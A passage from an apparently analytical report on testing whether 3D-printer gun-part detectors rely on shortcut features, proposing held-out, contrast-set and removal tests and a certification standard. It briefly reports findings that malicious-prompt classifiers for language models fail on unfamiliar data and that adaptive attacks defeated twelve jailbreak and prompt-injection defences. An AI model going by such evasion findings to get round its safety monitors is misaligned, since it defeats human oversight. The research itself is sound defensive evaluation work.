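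Veilleux-Lepage also points to photocopiers and image-editing programs that refuse to copy banknotes. Many copiers look for a pattern of small coloured circles that central banks print on the notes. The comparison makes gun detection look easier than it is, because a counterfeiter wants an exact copy of the note, including the pattern, while someone printing a gun only needs it to work. He doubts that putting similar marks in gun files would help. He suggests training classifiers on features that gun parts have in common, so his argument depends on those classifiers learning the right features.

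The benefit of the extra effort depends on how many people look for a way round the detector and how often they find one. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to print a banned part on printers with a detector. Fifty are experts who can always get past it. Of the other 950, half give up when the printer refuses and half look for an altered file that someone else has shared.

| Time in the year when a working altered file is available | People who succeed | People stopped |
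|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 525 | 475 |
| 6 months | 288 | 712 |
| 1 month | 90 | 910 |

Any change to a file defeats a hash list, so a detector that relied on one would stay in the first row permanently. It would still stop the 475 people who give up at once. A better detector adds the difference between the first row and the others, so its value depends on how quickly developers find altered files, retrain and get the update onto people's printers. These figures also assume that people who fail don't try again later. If 90% of the non-experts looked for an altered file and one was always available, the detector would stop only 95 people. The EFF expects ordinary users to follow the experts' lead, but neither it nor Veilleux-Lepage estimates what share of non-experts would look for altered files.

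According to *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026), the rules in New York and California could set a standard for the whole industry. If most manufacturers adopted the same detector, one update could improve detection on all their printers, but an altered file that got past the detector on one printer could also get past it on the others.

People who want a gun part least are the easiest to deter. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, an evader gives up when the cost of the changes exceeds the value of success. A curious hobbyist may reach that point after one refusal. Veilleux-Lepage notes that criminal networks sell printed guns for profit. These networks can spread the cost of evading a detector over every gun they sell. A detector could therefore prevent fewer crimes than the number of people it stops.

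## Tests that reveal reliance on an incidental feature

A developer can't tell from a high AUC on randomly held-out copies whether her detector relies on the chamfer, because those copies have the chamfer too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out more generally that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, which keeps scores high throughout development.

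Random splits can even favour the worse model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The table gives the AUC of each kind of network on each kind of test image.

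| Training images | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested with no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A developer who had only the lopsided photographs would see only the left-hand column of scores and would choose the network that relies on the watermark, even though that network does worst on the other two kinds of image.

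To reveal a shortcut, a developer needs test files that have the incidental feature without the defining feature, or the reverse. She can get them in several ways, each of which misses some shortcuts.

### Holding out designs

The smallest change is to keep all copies of a base design on the same side of the train-test split. With 28 designs, the developer trains on copies of 27, tests on copies of the one left out, and repeats this for every design. If some designs are adaptations of others, she should leave out the whole family at once, because related designs share incidental features.

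Li and colleagues combined a Beretta prop gun, a Desert Eagle and a PX4 into one pistol class in their 2018 gun images. They could have trained the network without any picture of the PX4 and then tested whether it recognised that gun.

A large drop in detection is a warning sign of a shortcut, but it can have other causes, such as unfamiliar working geometry in the new design. Geometry and the City Lab expects its detectors to miss new designs anyway, so a low score wouldn't show whether they use a shortcut.

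Which designs the detector misses is more informative than how many it misses. Suppose 20 of the 28 designs have the chamfer, and the detector catches 19 of those but only 2 of the 8 without it. If the chamfer made no difference and the designs were unrelated, misses this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 times.

The test cannot reveal reliance on a feature that every design has. If all 28 have the chamfer, a detector that relies on it will still recognise each design left out.

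### Holding out sources

A developer can also leave everything from one website, export program or scanner out of the training data, then test the detector on it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran this kind of test on classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. Each classifier computed a weighted sum of a language model's activations, the numbers the model produces while processing a prompt. Fomin tested the classifiers on new prompts from the collections used in training, then on a collection left out of training.

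| Language model | AUC, familiar collections | AUC, unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The share of malicious–harmless pairs that the Llama classifier ranked in the wrong order rose from about one in 250 to one in 11. Its accuracy on individual collections fell by one to 25 percentage points. One collection consists of ordinary emails from the energy company Enron. The classifier flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it hadn't, although the two figures come from different samples.

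Eleven of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so identifying the collection was enough to determine the label. A separate classifier identified the right collection 96.6% of the time. These collections don't explain the whole problem, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on the mixed collections, excluding one that was 95% malicious. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved results on unfamiliar collections by only 0.7 points.

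Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts caused the drop, and the experiment couldn't prove that they did. Leaving a collection out of training also removes any kind of attack found only in that collection. In addition, the AUC for unfamiliar collections pools scores from many separately trained classifiers, and differences in their scales may account for part of the drop.

Holding out one source will not reveal reliance on a trait that several sources share. If members of two gun forums use the same CAD program, that program's traces remain in the training data when one forum is left out. Fomin gives a similar warning about prompt collections that researchers built by similar methods. A developer also cannot assume that the result for one network applies to another. When Fomin left out a collection of attacks on AI agents, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of them and the smaller Qwen classifier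 caught none.

### Pairs that differ only in the defining feature

Altered copies all keep their original label, because a rotated gun part is still a gun part. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that an expert make one or more small edits to a test item that change the correct answer. The edited items form a contrast set. For example, if a model judges whether a sentence describes a picture of two chow dogs, changing "chow dogs" to "cats" makes a true sentence false and leaves the rest the same.

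For a gun-part detector, the expert would remove the working geometry and keep everything else, including the chamfer and the mesh, as for a matched negative. The developer then measures contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the detector gives the right verdict on every member. A detector that uses only the chamfer blocks both the original and the harmless version, so half of its verdicts are correct but its consistency is zero.

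Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten language datasets and found that leading models performed up to 25% worse on them. For many of these datasets, one person could make about 1,000 edited examples in roughly a week. Editing a mechanical part takes longer than editing a sentence, but 28 designs need far fewer edits.

The expert shouldn't see the detector's scores while editing, since the edits would then reflect that detector's weaknesses. Different people should make the matched negatives for training and the pairs for testing, because a detector can learn to recognise traces of the editing.

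Failing this test is more informative than passing it. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", because nobody can edit an example in every possible way. For example, a detector that blocks a file only if it finds both the chamfer and the working geometry would pass on every pair, because removing the working geometry stops the alarm. It would still miss a banned part that never had the chamfer.

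### Removing and adding suspected features

A developer can test whether that detector relies on the chamfer by removing the chamfer from the banned designs and leaving the working geometry in place. If the detector no longer flags the designs, it relied on the chamfer. The edited files are still banned designs, so they have to stay in a secure laboratory.

The reverse experiment uses only harmless files. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a "spurious score" for it. The tester takes inputs that lack the suspected feature and that the model doesn't assign to the class in question, adds the feature, and measures what share the model now assigns to that class. In the paper's experiments, a model counted as reliant on the feature if its score was above 0.85 and as not reliant if its score was below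 0.1. A developer could add the chamfer to 200 harmless brackets that her detector allows. If it then blocked 180 of them, the score would be 0.9, and she would also have direct evidence for premise 3.

These experiments can miss a shortcut when the detector has several to choose from. If the chamfer and a ribbed side are each enough to trigger an alarm, the alarm will still go off when only one is removed. Fomin found a similar effect. To find suspicious features, he left out each collection in turn and compared each feature's weight with its weight in the full classifier. In the Llama classifier, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights lost more than half of their weight when at least one of the collections was left out. Switching off all 14 lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated.

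A developer should therefore remove suspected features together as well as one at a time. Removing any piece may change the score simply because the remaining shape is unlike anything in the training data. To measure that effect, she also needs a control in which she removes an unsuspected piece of about the same size. The experiment still covers only features that somebody has thought to suspect.

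### Training on the suspected feature alone

Another test is to train a simple classifier on only the suspected features, such as a part's length and its numbers of triangles and separate pieces. If this classifier has an AUC of 0.99 and the full detector has 0.994, the test data give no good evidence that the detector has learned anything more. A packet-counting rule exposed a weak dataset in this way when it beat a system of neural networks at detecting network attacks.

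A high score shows that the suspected features would be enough, but the full detector may still use others. A low score is more conclusive. If the suspected features give an AUC of only 0.6, they alone can't explain the detector's 0.994, though it might combine them with something else. The developer can also check the files that the simple classifier gets wrong. If the detector makes the same mistakes, it is probably using the same features.

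The tester has to make sure that the suspected feature doesn't carry information from the rest of the file. In Dovrat and colleagues' experiment, the points that a network chose may have done so. PointNet reached 53.0% accuracy with two of those points, compared with 18.3% with two evenly spread ones.

### False positives on ordinary files

To find out how the detector will affect customers, the developer needs a random sample of the files that people actually print. She should set the threshold beforehand, using other files. When Fomin raised the threshold of the Llama classifier from 0.5 to 0.9, false positives on unfamiliar collections fell from 6.8% to 3.7%. The share of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a chatbot's safety rules) that the classifier caught also fell, from 71.2% to 59.5%.

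Reviewing the sample takes little work because nearly all ordinary files are harmless, so someone has to examine only the blocked ones. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 files would produce about three false positives. The developer should report the rate separately for each kind of file, because an average can hide a much higher rate for one kind. Fomin also tested a language model that he had instructed to act as a security analyst, and it flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts overall but 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection.

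The false-positive rate doesn't show why the detector blocked a file. If the detector blocks a harmless door switch that has the chamfer, the developer can remove the chamfer and submit the switch again. If the detector now allows the switch, the chamfer was at least part of the cause. If it still blocks the switch, the more likely cause is that the switch resembles a gun part.

Ordinary files contain so few banned designs that this test gives almost no information about misses. It also requires a company to collect designs from its customers, some of whom won't want to share them.

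### Independent testers who adapt

None of these tests includes an opponent who responds to the detector. Fomin says his method doesn't measure resistance to such opponents, and cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each one.

A company could test a gun-part detector by hiring an outside team to try to evade it, with a fixed amount of time, access to the detector's verdicts and a secure place to work. An attempt would count as a success only if a gun expert confirmed that the altered part would still function. The public report would give the number of attempts, successes and hours, but not the methods. If the team succeeds quickly with changes that have nothing to do with how the part works, the detector almost certainly depends on an incidental feature. If every successful change makes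 the part work less well, the detector is probably using the defining feature.

A team that finds nothing may just have lacked skill or time. PDF detectors that learned to stop one automated attacker failed against another, so a company should use more than one team. It should also repeat the test each time it retrains the detector, because the new version may rely on different features.

### What saliency maps can't settle

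A saliency map colours each part of an input by how much it appears to influence the classifier's score. This seems to make testing much easier, since the developer can run the detector on a gun part and check whether the map highlights the chamfer. Clark and colleagues describe a well-known success from 2019, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues used such a map to show that a classifier for horses and cars relied on a photographer's watermark.

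*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The first test compares a trained network's maps before and after replacing its weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned. The second compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. Two of the methods for producing maps, simple gradients and Grad-CAM, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps even when the weights were random.

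The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp boundaries in a picture without using a trained network. With integrated gradients, another popular method, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many of the network's layers. The map's values had changed a great deal, but a person looking at it might not have noticed. This makes it harder to check whether a detector relies on a chamfer, because a chamfer creates sharp edges and could be highlighted whether or not the detector uses it.

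Clark and colleagues found this problem with watermarks in 2026. They applied five popular methods to their cat and dog networks, and the resulting maps highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network, including those that had never seen a watermark in training. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance that the methods assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. The map in the 2019 case might therefore have highlighted the watermark even if the network had ignored it.

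In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag, stripes or background blur to training images so that some networks relied on them. Saliency maps could confirm reliance on a visible mark when the researchers already knew what to look for. The maps worked less well for blur, and sometimes suggested that a network relied on a mark it didn't use. The researchers also asked 200 people to use various explanations to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. None of the explanations helped people who hadn't been told about the possible shortcuts. Among those who had been told, only a method that measures reliance on a named concept helped, and only for visible marks.

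*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that a broad class of feature-attribution methods can give the same explanation for models that behave very differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear (they rise and fall together). The chamfer and the working geometry are perfectly collinear in the invented collection. One detector could therefore use the chamfer and another the working geometry with equal success, and no single ranking would be right for both.

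*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises saliency maps over meaningful regions of many images, and reports finding shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks blocks of each image by importance and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings from different models.

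*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that averaging saliency maps can hide shortcut features whose position varies, as the chamfer's does when the developer turns the part. It groups similar maps instead, then intervenes on the highlighted regions to see whether the model's performance changes. This is a sensible way to use saliency maps on gun parts. The maps could suggest features to remove, and the removal test would show whether those features matter.

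### A protocol for 28 designs

Suppose a developer has 28 base designs from ten families and about 9,200 altered copies. Before training, gun experts mark the working geometry of each design. The developer lists the incidental features she suspects, including the chamfer, and writes down how she will set the threshold and judge the results.

She trains ten detectors, each without one family and a tenth of the harmless objects, and never splits copies of the same object between the training and held-out sets. She repeats this from five random starting points, for a total of 50 training runs. A laptop should be enough, since the Columbia lab trained its networks on one. She then leaves out each source in turn.

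The central test uses four versions of every design, 112 files in all. A detector trained without that design's family classifies each version. The table shows the results expected from two ideal detectors and an invented result for a real one.

| Version of the design | Detector that uses working geometry | Detector that uses the chamfer | Invented result: blocked, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Blocks | Blocks | 28 |
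| Without working geometry | Allows | Blocks | 20 |
| Without chamfer | Blocks | Allows | 8 |
| Without either | Allows | Allows | 1 |

In the invented result, the detector blocks 48 of the 56 files that have the chamfer and 9 of the 56 that don't, a difference of 70 percentage points. It blocks 36 of the 56 files with the working geometry and 21 of the 56 without it, a difference of 27 points. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 0.43. Hermann and colleagues used this measure of reliance, which is applied here to features that are either present or absent. The measure would be 1 for a detector that uses only the chamfer and −1 for one that uses only the working geometry.

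Removing the working geometry is the most important step, because it doesn't require anyone to guess which incidental feature the detector relies on. If the detector still raises an alarm, something other than the working geometry is enough to cause it.

The developer should calculate her intervals from the number of designs, not the number of copies. If the detectors catch 25 of the 28 held-out designs, the detection rate is 89%, with a 95% interval from 72% to 98%. Treating the 9,200 copies as independent would give an interval from 88.7% to 89.9%, which is far too narrow. Even 28 may be too high a count when the designs come from only ten families. If the detectors caught every design in all ten, the interval for new families would run from 69% to 100%. To show that a detector catches at least 99% of new designs, the developer would need to test it on about 370 unrelated designs with no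 misses.

The other tests complete the published results.

| Test | Files | Figures to publish | Sign of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out families | All copies of the 28 designs | Designs caught, with interval | Misses concentrated among designs that lack a suspected feature |
| Held-out sources | Every website and export program in turn | Detection and false-positive rates for each source | A large drop on unfamiliar sources |
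| Added feature | 200 harmless parts that the detector allows | Share blocked after the feature is added, with interval | A share above 0.85 |
| Suspected features alone | The full detector's training and test files | AUC of both classifiers | Nearly equal scores and the same mistakes |
| Ordinary files | At least 30,000 different files | False-positive rate at the fixed threshold, by type of file | Blocked files pass once the feature is gone |
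| Independent testers | Altered files that experts confirm would work | Attempts, successes and hours | Quick success through changes that don't affect function |

The developer could treat premise 2 as confirmed for her detector if at least 20 of the 28 alarms persist without the working geometry and at least 20 stop when she removes one small incidental feature. With 20 out of 28, the 95% interval runs from 51% to 87%, so in each case the true share is probably more than half. The invented result just meets both conditions. She would also need to define "small" in advance, such as at most 5% of the part's surface.

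The result counts against the premise if at most two alarms persist without the working geometry and at most two stop when she removes all the suspected incidental features together. The detectors must also catch at least 26 of the 28 held-out designs and do about as well on unfamiliar sources. With two out of 28, the true share could still be as high as 24%, so this result would rule out heavy reliance on a shortcut but not occasional reliance. Anything in between indicates partial reliance, and the measure of reliance shows whether the detector depends more on the working geometry or on the incidental features.

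If the detectors miss most of the held-out designs, they will raise too few alarms for the removal test. The developer can then run the four versions through a detector trained on all 28 designs. The result would show what that detector uses to recognise known designs, but not whether premise 2 is true of it.

Testing a single detector can't settle premise 2, because the premise is about how classifiers of this kind behave in general. Several groups would have to run the protocol with different networks and different classes of part.

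### What a standard could require

California may let manufacturers certify their own printers if an ASTM standard leads the state to set its own requirements, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026). A company that tests its detector on random copies of its training designs could honestly report an AUC of 0.999 even if the detector uses only the chamfer.

The California Legislature's earlier draft called for limits on false positives and misses, but those limits alone wouldn't prevent a detector from relying on an incidental feature. A detector that uses the chamfer could meet both limits if the test contained only copies of known designs and household objects. A standard would also have to specify the test files.

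The standard could require companies to report how many unrelated designs they used, to keep design families and sources apart when they split their data, and to publish separate false-positive rates for small hardware parts. It could also cap the share of alarms that persist without the working geometry. These requirements would apply equally to geometric signatures, so the standard wouldn't have to favour one kind of detector.

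An independent laboratory would need a set of designs and edited pairs that no developer had trained on. New York's planned library of gun files could provide one, but the state would have to withhold some of the designs from detector developers and replace them as developers learned what they were.
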